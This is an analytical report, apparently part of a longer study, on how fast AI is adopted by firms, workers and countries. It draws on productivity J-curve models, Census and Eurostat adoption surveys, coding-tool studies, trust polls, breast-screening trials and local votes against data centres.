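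*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this omission affects the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each producing one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its work for two years, then returns them to production.

| | Output that statistics count | Reorganisation work, not counted | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
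| Year 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| Year 3 | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the employees are producing as much as before. In the third year it jumps by 21%, about twice the true gain. Plotted over time, it forms a rough J, dipping and then rising above its starting point.

The effect was large for computers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, with such assets counted, American total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official statistics therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The effect of AI was still small when they wrote, four years before ChatGPT.

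A dip in productivity is no evidence that the rise in the J-curve will follow, because a firm that wastes its money on AI also shows a dip. It is more informative to look at whether firms are making the investments that the rise depends on, and so far most are not. The NC Department of Commerce reports that 63% of AI-using businesses in North Carolina had made no operational changes to support AI. Just 16% had developed new workflows, and 16% had trained their staff.

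### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that did between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It had reached 21.7% by July, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees once a year. The share using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Business Forum's *Romanian companies fall behind on AI usage, says Eurostat* (2025). Denmark had the highest rate, 42%, and Romania the lowest, 5.2%.

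| | All firms surveyed | Firms with 250 or more employees | Firms with 1 to 4 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.7% (July 2026) | 37% (spring 2026) | 20.8% (July 2026) |
| European Union | 20% (2025) | About 55% (2025) | Not surveyed |

The 55% is the sum of figures from two sources. Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size* gives 41.2% for large firms in 2024, and AI World says use grew by 13.9% among large firms and 5.8% among small firms in the following year. Those increases must be in percentage points, because small firms are the great majority, and the overall rate could not have risen from 13.5% to 20% if their use had grown by only about a twentieth.

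Large firms have specialists, data and budgets for experiments. They also have more departments, so at least one is more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a J-shaped pattern of adoption in American data, with the very smallest firms slightly ahead of those just above them in size. In Europe, smaller firms lag in every country examined in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026).

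The American and European figures in the table are not directly comparable because the surveys ask different questions. Until November 2025 the American survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the reported rate jumped from about 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau changed this to any business function. The European survey asks about each of eight technologies, which helps people remember what they use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses the relationship between narrow and broad use in Europe to estimate that about 34% of American firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if asked the European questions. That is a rough extrapolation, but surveys of workers also show higher use in the United States than in Europe.

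Counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is in use, because over half of American employees work for the 1% of firms with 250 or more staff. Weighting by employment raises the American rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A survey of senior managers, cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), gives a much higher figure, with 78% of the workforce at firms that had adopted AI. The Census survey's figures are also open to question, because about one business in ten answers it.

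Firms and workers that use AI mostly use it lightly. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it every day. In a survey of small and medium-sized European firms published in October 2026, 42% used AI or automated management tools, and most of those called their use limited and experimental (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026)).

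If adoption keeps growing at its recent pace, about 8 percentage points a year in the United States and 6.5 in the European Union, 50% to 60% of firms would be using AI by the end of 2030. Many would still use it for only a few tasks in one or two departments.

### Why the others don't

Eurostat's best-known figures on obstacles don't show that a shortage of skills is decisive across all firms, because they cover only firms that had considered AI and decided against it. Of these, 70.3% were deterred by a lack of relevant expertise, 53.6% by uncertainty about legal consequences, 52.7% by privacy and 38.4% by cost. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* points out that these firms were 11.1% of all firms in the survey, so the 70.3% comes to less than 8% of European firms.

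If 20% of firms use AI and 11% considered it but rejected it, then 69% have not seriously considered it, about six times as many as rejected it.

In the American survey, the question goes to every firm that doesn't plan to use AI, and the answers are very different. In North Carolina, which closely tracks the national average, 63% of these firms said AI was not applicable to their business, 22% cited a lack of knowledge about it and 22% cited privacy or security. Only 7% said it was too expensive, and 6% said they lacked skilled staff.

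A firm can be right that AI is "not applicable" to its work. A roofer may lose nothing by ignoring chatbots, but an owner who has never tried AI for writing quotes, chasing invoices or answering customers can't know whether it would help. Most non-users don't use AI because nobody in the firm has found a use worth the trouble, and cheaper AI would do little to change that. Software suppliers might do more by adding AI to the accounting or booking program the roofer already has.

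### What happened when programmers got AI

Programmers use AI more extensively than almost anyone else, and their work leaves detailed records. Two 2026 studies of those records produced results that seem at first to conflict.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests merged per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but this took ten months.

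Not all of the doubling is clearly due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. By this measure, AI raised output by about 12% immediately, and to about 1.5 times its original level as people used the tools more. The rest of the increase appeared for everyone at the same time in early 2026. It could reflect better models, automated reviews or something unrelated to AI, so the true effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

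The age of the code mattered too. Developers produced 44% more in repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Changes to old code, like changes to an old factory, have to fit around decisions made years earlier.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. It measured output at several stages of production, from lines of code to finished releases, and separated autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from agents. The figures below are multiples of earlier output. The formula for the middle column is explained underneath.

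| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | With agents as well, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | Starting point | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The commits row shows the 180% rise in coding activity that news reports usually quote, and the last row shows the 30% rise in releases.

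The studies mostly agree when compared on the same measure. He and his co-authors, who studied a single company, found that pull requests doubled. Demirer and his co-authors found that pull requests rose 2.5 times. The small increase they found was in releases, which the single-company study didn't measure. Between a pull request and a release, someone has to review the change, test it with everything else, decide whether customers want it and take responsibility for shipping it.

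The formula describes how such a bottleneck works. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Economists summarise how easily one can replace the other in a number called the elasticity of substitution, where zero means not at all and anything above one means fairly easily. Demirer and his co-authors estimate it at 0.25, and the weight on the previous stage's output at 0.75. In the standard equation for this kind of production, if the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

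(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. If A is 3.3, the result is about 1.5. If A is infinite, the first term disappears and the result is still only about 1.6. Unlimited free code would therefore raise output at the next stage by less than 60%, and each later stage would reduce the gain again. Agents did better than this because they can take on several stages themselves, for example by preparing whole pull requests.

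Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a team that ships every month may keep to that schedule while putting twice as much into each version. But the study also covered app stores, where the gains were smaller still. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet together the new apps were used no more in their first three months than earlier ones had been. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

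The company in the first study got past a bottleneck in code review by letting AI do much of the reviewing. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced twice the load. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%. The share that developers later had to reverse did not rise. This suggests that obvious errors did not become more common, but problems that take years to surface, such as code nobody on the staff understands, would mostly not show up in that figure.

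The two studies disagree about what drives the gains over time. In the single company, output rose with accumulated use, and AI users gained no more than non-users after a new model came out. On GitHub, the gains among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, stayed flat for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. If practice matters most, each organisation has to spend its own months learning, whereas if the model matters most, everyone improves on release day. The GitHub evidence looks somewhat stronger, because by the later releases the single-company study had only 36 developers who didn't use AI to compare with.

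### Who gains from a change, and who gets the blame

One executive can rewrite the review process at a software company, but the people who could change how a hospital, bank or ministry works often have good reasons of their own not to.

Suppose a manager can start an AI project with a 70% chance of saving £1 million and a 30% chance of a failure costing £500,000. On average the organisation would gain £550,000, so it should go ahead. But the manager would get a £10,000 bonus if the project succeeded, and would lose their job and £100,000 in future pay if it failed. On average the manager would lose £23,000 by starting it, so a sensible manager would ask for another pilot. Pilots that never end often mean that the organisation has left the risk with someone who would get little of the gain.

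Legal liability also slows adoption, especially at first. Courts usually judge a doctor or engineer against what competent colleagues would have done. Someone who follows normal practice and makes a mistake has a defence, while someone who relied on unfamiliar software may not, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. Once most of the profession uses the software, not using it becomes the risk, so liability can then speed up adoption by the rest.

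Professional licences set a limit that better AI alone doesn't remove. In many countries the law requires a licensed person to sign a prescription, an audit or the drawings for a bridge. If an engineer spends eight hours preparing drawings and two hours checking them, AI that does all the preparation raises the engineer's output fivefold at most. Going further requires less checking or a change in the law. Firms outside the licensed professions are also cautious about removing people from decisions. In the European survey of smaller firms, only 2% let their systems make decisions entirely without people.

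Procurement rules meant to prevent corruption and waste are designed for products that stay the same while officials compare bids. If a public hospital takes 18 months to write its requirements, invite offers, check security and sign a contract, suppliers will have replaced the models it tested several times over. Separate budgets can also slow change. The radiology department may have to pay for software whose savings appear in the hospital's staffing budget, so no one in radiology gains by asking for it.

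Employees know best which parts of their work AI could do, but they may fear that saying so will cost them their jobs. It is safer to use AI quietly and keep the time saved. Allen cites research in which executives expected larger productivity gains and fewer jobs than their employees did, which gives employees some reason to be wary. So far, though, only 2% of firms using AI report that it has led to job losses, according to Bonney and her co-authors. Some employers have tried to force employees to use AI, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who refused. Such pressure can get people to use the tools, but it is much less likely to make them suggest how AI could replace them.

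### Breast screening

AI-supported breast screening has unusually good evidence, so it is a fair test of how much proof organisations need before they change how they work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal reading or to a system in which AI first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas.

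Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, which means a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would need about 112,000 readings instead of 200,000.

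Few programmes had adopted such a system by the end of 2025. They are hard to count exactly because regions and hospitals often choose their own methods, and many run pilots alongside routine screening. The region around Copenhagen has used AI in its programme since November 2021, and Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of its two readers with software in 2023. Twelve German screening sites used AI in a study of over 460,000 women. But apparently no large country had yet made AI standard throughout a national programme, and Britain had only just announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women.

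Part of the delay comes from gathering evidence. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its last in December 2022. The researchers then had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer between screenings. By the time they published, the software they had tested was almost five years old, and a health service that wants proof for the current version would have to start again.

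Existing rules also affect how much organisations can gain from AI. Germany's screening programme requires two doctors to read every mammogram, so AI can't reduce the number of readings there until the rule changes. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each image, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. The benefit to American clinics would have to come from the extra cancers AI finds, and whether they buy it depends on whether insurers pay for it.

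Payment can lead organisations to adopt a technology very quickly, sometimes one that doesn't help. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra in 2002 for an earlier kind of detection software, and within about a decade most American clinics were using it. In a large study published in 2015, Lehman and colleagues found that it did not improve detection. Health services that now insist on trials have a good reason, and in this case the trial was worth waiting for. The years of delay after a good result are harder to defend, because they go mostly on procurement, computer systems and rules about who may read an image.

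### The case for a faster change

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread through organisations faster than electricity did. People can use it on phones and computers they already own, and only 7% of AI-using firms in North Carolina had bought new equipment for it. Beginners can get useful results within a minute because they give it instructions in ordinary language, whereas early users of office computers needed a course. Bonney and her co-authors found that employees used AI in 23% of American firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some people don't wait for their employer.

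Organisations take years to adopt new technology. The share of European firms using AI rose from 7.7% to 20% in four years, and electric motors took about two decades to supply 5% of American factory power.

New firms can also start without old routines. Allen cites research showing that younger firms are active users of AI and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. A firm founded today has no reviewers to retrain or old records to convert, and it can hire for the jobs AI leaves to people. The company that doubled its output saw larger gains in its newer code, which suggests that a fresh start helps even within one organisation.

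New firms take time to become a large part of an economy. In the United States, businesses less than a year old employ roughly 2% of private-sector workers. Four years of new firms would therefore employ at most about 8% by the end of 2030, and less because many will close. AI may let them produce more than their share of employment suggests. They will also put pressure on older competitors, which is how many steam-powered factories were forced to close. But new clinics need the same licences as existing ones, and new suppliers to a ministry must go through the same tenders as established suppliers.

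Easy access mainly speeds up adoption and occasional use. Redesigning the work still takes people who understand both the job and the tool and have permission to change things. The company in the pull-request study had such people, unlimited AI and an order from senior management, conditions the study describes as close to ideal, and it still needed ten months to double one stage of its production. For a large hospital or government department, several years seems a realistic minimum, so one that hasn't started by 2028 will probably still be partway through in 2030.

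## Does distrust keep AI from being used?

Distrust stops few people from trying AI, but it limits what people let AI do for them, and public opposition has begun to limit where companies can build data centres. People who distrust AI can decline to use it, which lowers adoption, or use it but check or restrict what it does, which lowers intensity of use. They can also vote and campaign against it, which affects people who trust AI too, for example when a school district bans chatbots.

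### What the surveys found

The largest survey of trust in AI, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), asked people in 47 countries how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. The University of Melbourne researchers ran the study independently, with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. They asked each person about generative AI, medical AI, AI for hiring or AI in general, so their average combines quite different uses.

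Other surveys measured related attitudes. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) covers trust in AI across five countries. Edelman is a public relations company that advises clients on trust, so it has an interest in presenting it as important. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports Americans' views on the pace of AI development.

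| Survey | People surveyed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, winter 2024–25 | 48,340 in 47 countries | 46% willing to trust AI: 39% in advanced economies, 57% in emerging ones |
| Edelman, October 2025 | About 5,000 in five countries | Trust in AI: China 87%, Brazil 67%, Germany 39%, Britain 36%, United States 32% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 in the United States | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
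| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 in the United States | 64% think AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly |

People often trust AI and worry about it at the same time. Two-thirds of Brazilians trust AI by Edelman's measure. But about half are mainly concerned about its growing use, according to IT-Online's report on Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries. Gillespie and her co-authors found that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society. So someone can rely on a chatbot to summarise a letter and still worry about what AI will do to jobs.

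### More trust in poorer countries, more use in richer ones

The table compares the Melbourne figures for five countries with Microsoft's estimates of adoption.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Say they use AI at least every few months | Microsoft's estimate of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 92% | 8.7% (2025, shared regional estimate) |
| United Arab Emirates | 65% | 91% | 73.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
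| Singapore | 50% | 73% | 64.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| South Korea | 44% | 61% | 40.6% (second quarter of 2026) |
| United States | 41% | 53% | 33.0% (second quarter of 2026) |

The two measures of use differ enormously for Nigeria because the Melbourne survey was online and 78% of its Nigerian respondents had a university degree. In India, 87% did. The survey therefore describes educated people with internet access, who are a minority of Nigerians. The researchers report that trust is still higher in emerging economies after adjusting for age and education, but they can't adjust for the opinions of people who are offline because the survey didn't reach them.

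Many of those people have hardly formed an opinion of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya. Trust in AI could fall in poorer countries as more people there encounter its mistakes, or rise as they find it useful.

The higher trust in emerging economies may reflect a lack of alternatives. A person with no doctor nearby compares a chatbot's medical advice with no advice at all, rather than with a doctor's. In emerging economies, 82% of people familiar with AI had experienced or seen benefits from it, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Whatever the reason for the higher trust, distrust is a poor explanation for low adoption in countries like Nigeria, where many people who might be glad to try AI can't afford a phone.

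In some rich countries, more people use AI than are willing to trust it. In Finland, only 25% of people are willing to trust AI, but 55% use it at least every few months.

Among the four richer countries in the table, adoption does rise with trust. Trust may lead people to use AI, using AI may lead people to trust it, or something else, such as confidence in government, may encourage both. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI, compared with a global average of 54%. In the United States, 67% distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust the companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

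### Does trust lead to use?

In a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults, people who used AI more also trusted it more (NORC, *AI Adoption Report*, 2026).

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Have some or a lot of trust in information from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 56% |
| Never | 38% | 20% |

These figures imply that about 85% of people who trust AI's information use AI, compared with about 40% of those who don't. If trust caused the whole difference, persuading everyone to trust AI would raise the share of users from 62% to 85%, but if the difference existed only because using AI leads people to trust it, persuasion would add no users. The true effect is probably between the two, so distrust could be keeping up to 23% of American adults from using AI in their personal lives.

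Changes over time suggest that the effect is well below that maximum. Gillespie and her co-authors had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work had risen from 54% to 67%.

Larger drops in trust did not consistently go with slower growth in use. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and use at work rose by only two percentage points. But in Finland, willingness didn't change, and use rose by just one percentage point. In the United States, willingness fell by 0.3 points while use rose by 29 percentage points.

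Edelman found that trust rose between November 2023 and October 2025 in all five countries it surveyed. It asked a different question and started a year later, after many people had tried a chatbot. AI use grew in both periods, whether trust rose or fell.

Young Americans are another case of rising use despite distrust. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 in 2026 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. NORC found that this age group was also the most likely to use AI.

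People who rarely or never use AI give different reasons depending on the question. Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month why they didn't use it more, and between 43% (in China) and 70% (in the United States) mentioned distrust or worries about their data. Gillespie and her co-authors asked employees who never used AI at work, and 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, 19% preferred to work without it and only 12% said they didn't trust it. Since 27% of employees never used AI at work, those who cited distrust made up about 3% of all employees. Edelman's figures are higher partly because they include privacy worries, and partly because they cover life outside work, where nobody expects people to use AI.

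Distrust has a much larger effect on what people would let AI do for them. Edelman asked people whether they would soon be comfortable letting AI manage their finances. Of those who trusted AI, 67% said yes, compared with 11% of those who distrusted it. The answers for healthcare and large purchases were similar. These are opinions about hypothetical services, but they suggest that distrust could slow the spread of agents more than it has slowed chatbots.

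### Choosing between a person and a machine

Experiments can separate cause from correlation because researchers decide at random what each participant sees. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do on a business course. Some first watched a statistical model make these forecasts. Participants then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person.

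Giving people a little control removed much of this reluctance. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly. About three-quarters of them chose to use the model, compared with about a third of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Participants chose the model more often even when they could adjust its forecasts by only two points on a 100-point scale.

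People don't always prefer human advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to estimate a quantity, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. They measured the advice's influence as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

When participants believed that advice came from an algorithm, they moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward it. Someone who guessed that a person in a photograph weighed 70 kg and then heard "80 kg" would, at that rate, change the answer to 74.5 kg. When participants believed that identical advice came from other people, they moved 30% of the way on average. Experts in forecasting relied less on algorithms' advice than ordinary participants did, and their answers were less accurate as a result.

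People's willingness to use AI also depends on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people were more willing to use algorithms for tasks they considered objective, such as financial advice, than for personal ones like dating. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. Of those told that a doctor would carry it out, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told that a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same. People worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. They objected much less when a doctor made the final decision with a computer's help.

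All these experiments are older than ChatGPT, and people now have years of experience with AI that answers in ordinary language. Still, the experiments show that distrust can change what people choose, and that a product's design can reverse that effect. A bank will probably persuade more customers to use an AI agent by letting them amend its plan before it moves their money than by advertising the agent's accuracy.

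### Is the distrust justified?

Some of the distrust is justified. The testing company Artificial Analysis looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. In October and November 2026 it reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

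The rate of wrong answers also depends on how much a model knows. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions and guesses on 59% of the rest gives wrong answers to about 24% of the whole set. A model that knows just as much but guesses on only 4% of the rest gives wrong answers to fewer than 2%. A user who has only seen confident, fluent answers can't easily tell which kind of model they have.

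Chatbots also made mistakes on questions with an official answer. In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, NPR reported in November 2026. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

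AP-NORC found that 12% of American adults had used AI or planned to use it to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and 14% got a wrong answer, about 4.5 million people would be misinformed.

Users can check AI's work for errors, but that takes time. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand, while AI drafts it in one minute and a person needs ten minutes to check it. If 5% of drafts contain a mistake that would take four hours to fix later, skipping the check adds an average of 12 minutes per report. The ten-minute check is therefore worthwhile, and AI saves 19 minutes. If only 2% of drafts contain such a mistake, skipping the check adds about five minutes on average, so users can skip it and save about 24 minutes. More reliable models therefore lead people to use AI more intensively, because some checks become unnecessary.

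General distrust of AI evidently doesn't make people careful with a particular answer. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

### Bans in schools

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, Education Week reported that month. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. The two districts have about 1.3 million students, less than 3% of US public school students, but smaller districts may follow their example.

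The case for a ban is that AI may stop children learning, even if all its answers are correct. The evidence is thin. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers, reported by Education Week in November, found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. That is a stronger argument for restricting AI that writes essays than for banning an AI maths tutor.

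School bans may not last or work very well. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. Districts also have little control over the phones and computers that students use at home. Some employees also use AI despite workplace bans. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of AI-using employees whose organisation had banned generative AI admitted to breaking rules on its use, for example by uploading confidential information to public tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Part of the difference arises because employees without a policy have fewer rules to break.

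### Votes against data centres

American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to the CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) lists 21 of the votes in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Five Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what the largest AI sites need. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory.

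These votes are weak evidence of distrust in AI itself. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the speed of AI construction. A resident can use ChatGPT every day and still vote against a noisy data center that might raise electricity prices.

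Data centres don't always raise that price, and IEA analysts point out that they can lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, or $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 2 TWh without needing new equipment lowers this to $83. If it needs new lines and power stations that cost $400 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the price rises to $117. Regulators can avoid the increase by charging the data centre for the equipment it needs. That might win over some voters, but not those who object to noise or water use.

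### How much capacity has opposition delayed?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch (2026), a research project that tracks such disputes. It counted another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, as reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two quarters total 120 projects and $198 billion, although some delayed projects may be counted twice.

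How much capacity opposition affected depends on what the announced dollar sums cover. A complete AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips. If the sums cover all of that, opposition affected 4 to 5 GW, but the average project would be only about 40 MW, which seems small for a site that provokes a campaign. Many of the sums probably leave out the chips, because tenants buy them later. Land, buildings and power equipment cost roughly $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, which would put the affected capacity at 13 to 20 GW.

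Most proposed data centres would never have opened, even without opposition. If one in five would otherwise have been running by 2030, opposition in those six months held up 1 to 4 GW. That is at most 3% of the 155 GW that the world's data centres may need at peak in 2030. If opposition continued at this pace until the end of 2028, the total would be 5 to 24 GW, or 3% to 15%. Many of those projects would open late or move elsewhere, so a final loss of a few per cent looks most likely. Every step in this estimate is rough, and some of the delay would overlap with waits for grid connections.

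Statewide bans could cause much larger losses than local ones, because a developer can get round a town's ban by moving to the next county. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were 833 local opposition groups by June. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

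Texas matters most, because developers who can't get power elsewhere often go there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. A long moratorium in Texas would probably delay more capacity than all of November's local votes combined.

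### Convenience or a serious accident

Facebook's experience supports the view that convenience overcomes distrust. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Many people said they would leave, and politicians in the US and Europe held hearings. But Facebook's daily users rose from 1.45 billion that month to 1.52 billion in December. Anyone who left would have lost touch with friends immediately, while the harm from staying was distant and uncertain.

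Japan's nuclear industry shows how one accident can stop a country from using a technology. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, and they supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. The country then shut down even the undamaged ones for new safety checks and ran no reactors between September 2013 and August 2015. Fewer than half of the 54 had restarted by 2025. The government could stop the whole industry because every reactor needed its approval, and utilities could burn imported gas instead, though at great expense.

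Distrust is less likely to limit the use of chatbots than the use of driverless taxis or AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor. Chatbots resemble Facebook more than nuclear power because people use them for many small tasks, errors usually harm one person at a time, and users can switch to another company's model after a scandal. Driverless taxis and diagnostic AI need permits, an accident can injure people who never chose to use them, and people can still use human drivers and doctors instead.

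In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because it said the company had misrepresented what happened, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024. Waymo kept its permit and went on expanding, because regulators treated the accident as one company's failure. Regulators would find it harder to limit a suspension to one company if several relied on the same AI model and it failed in all their cars. If that suspension began in 2028 and lasted as long as Japan's, it would keep those cars off the road until 2030.

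## Why would developing economies adopt more slowly even with access?

Poorer countries have usually started using new technologies later than rich ones, and then used them less. AI reached most of the world almost at once, but people in poorer countries use it much less even when they are online. Low wages, small firms and a shortage of office work explain much of the difference, and none of these will change much by 2030. AI is more useful to poorer countries when it supplies expertise people can't otherwise get.

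### Two centuries of late starts and light use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones sooner. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the delay before a country starts using a technology from how intensively it then uses it. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. In simplified form, they assume that use in each country follows the curve

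log of use = a + b × year + c × log(years since the technology arrived)

The values of b and c describe the technology and are the same everywhere. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens, growing as much between years 1 and 10 as between years 10 and 100. If a country's curve is still bending, the technology must have arrived recently, so the researchers infer the delay from the bend. The value of a gives the country's intensity of use. The researchers adjust for national income, so a gap in intensity reflects more than lower income.

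| Technology | Invented | Average delay | Intensity in the average country (Western countries = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 years | 47% |

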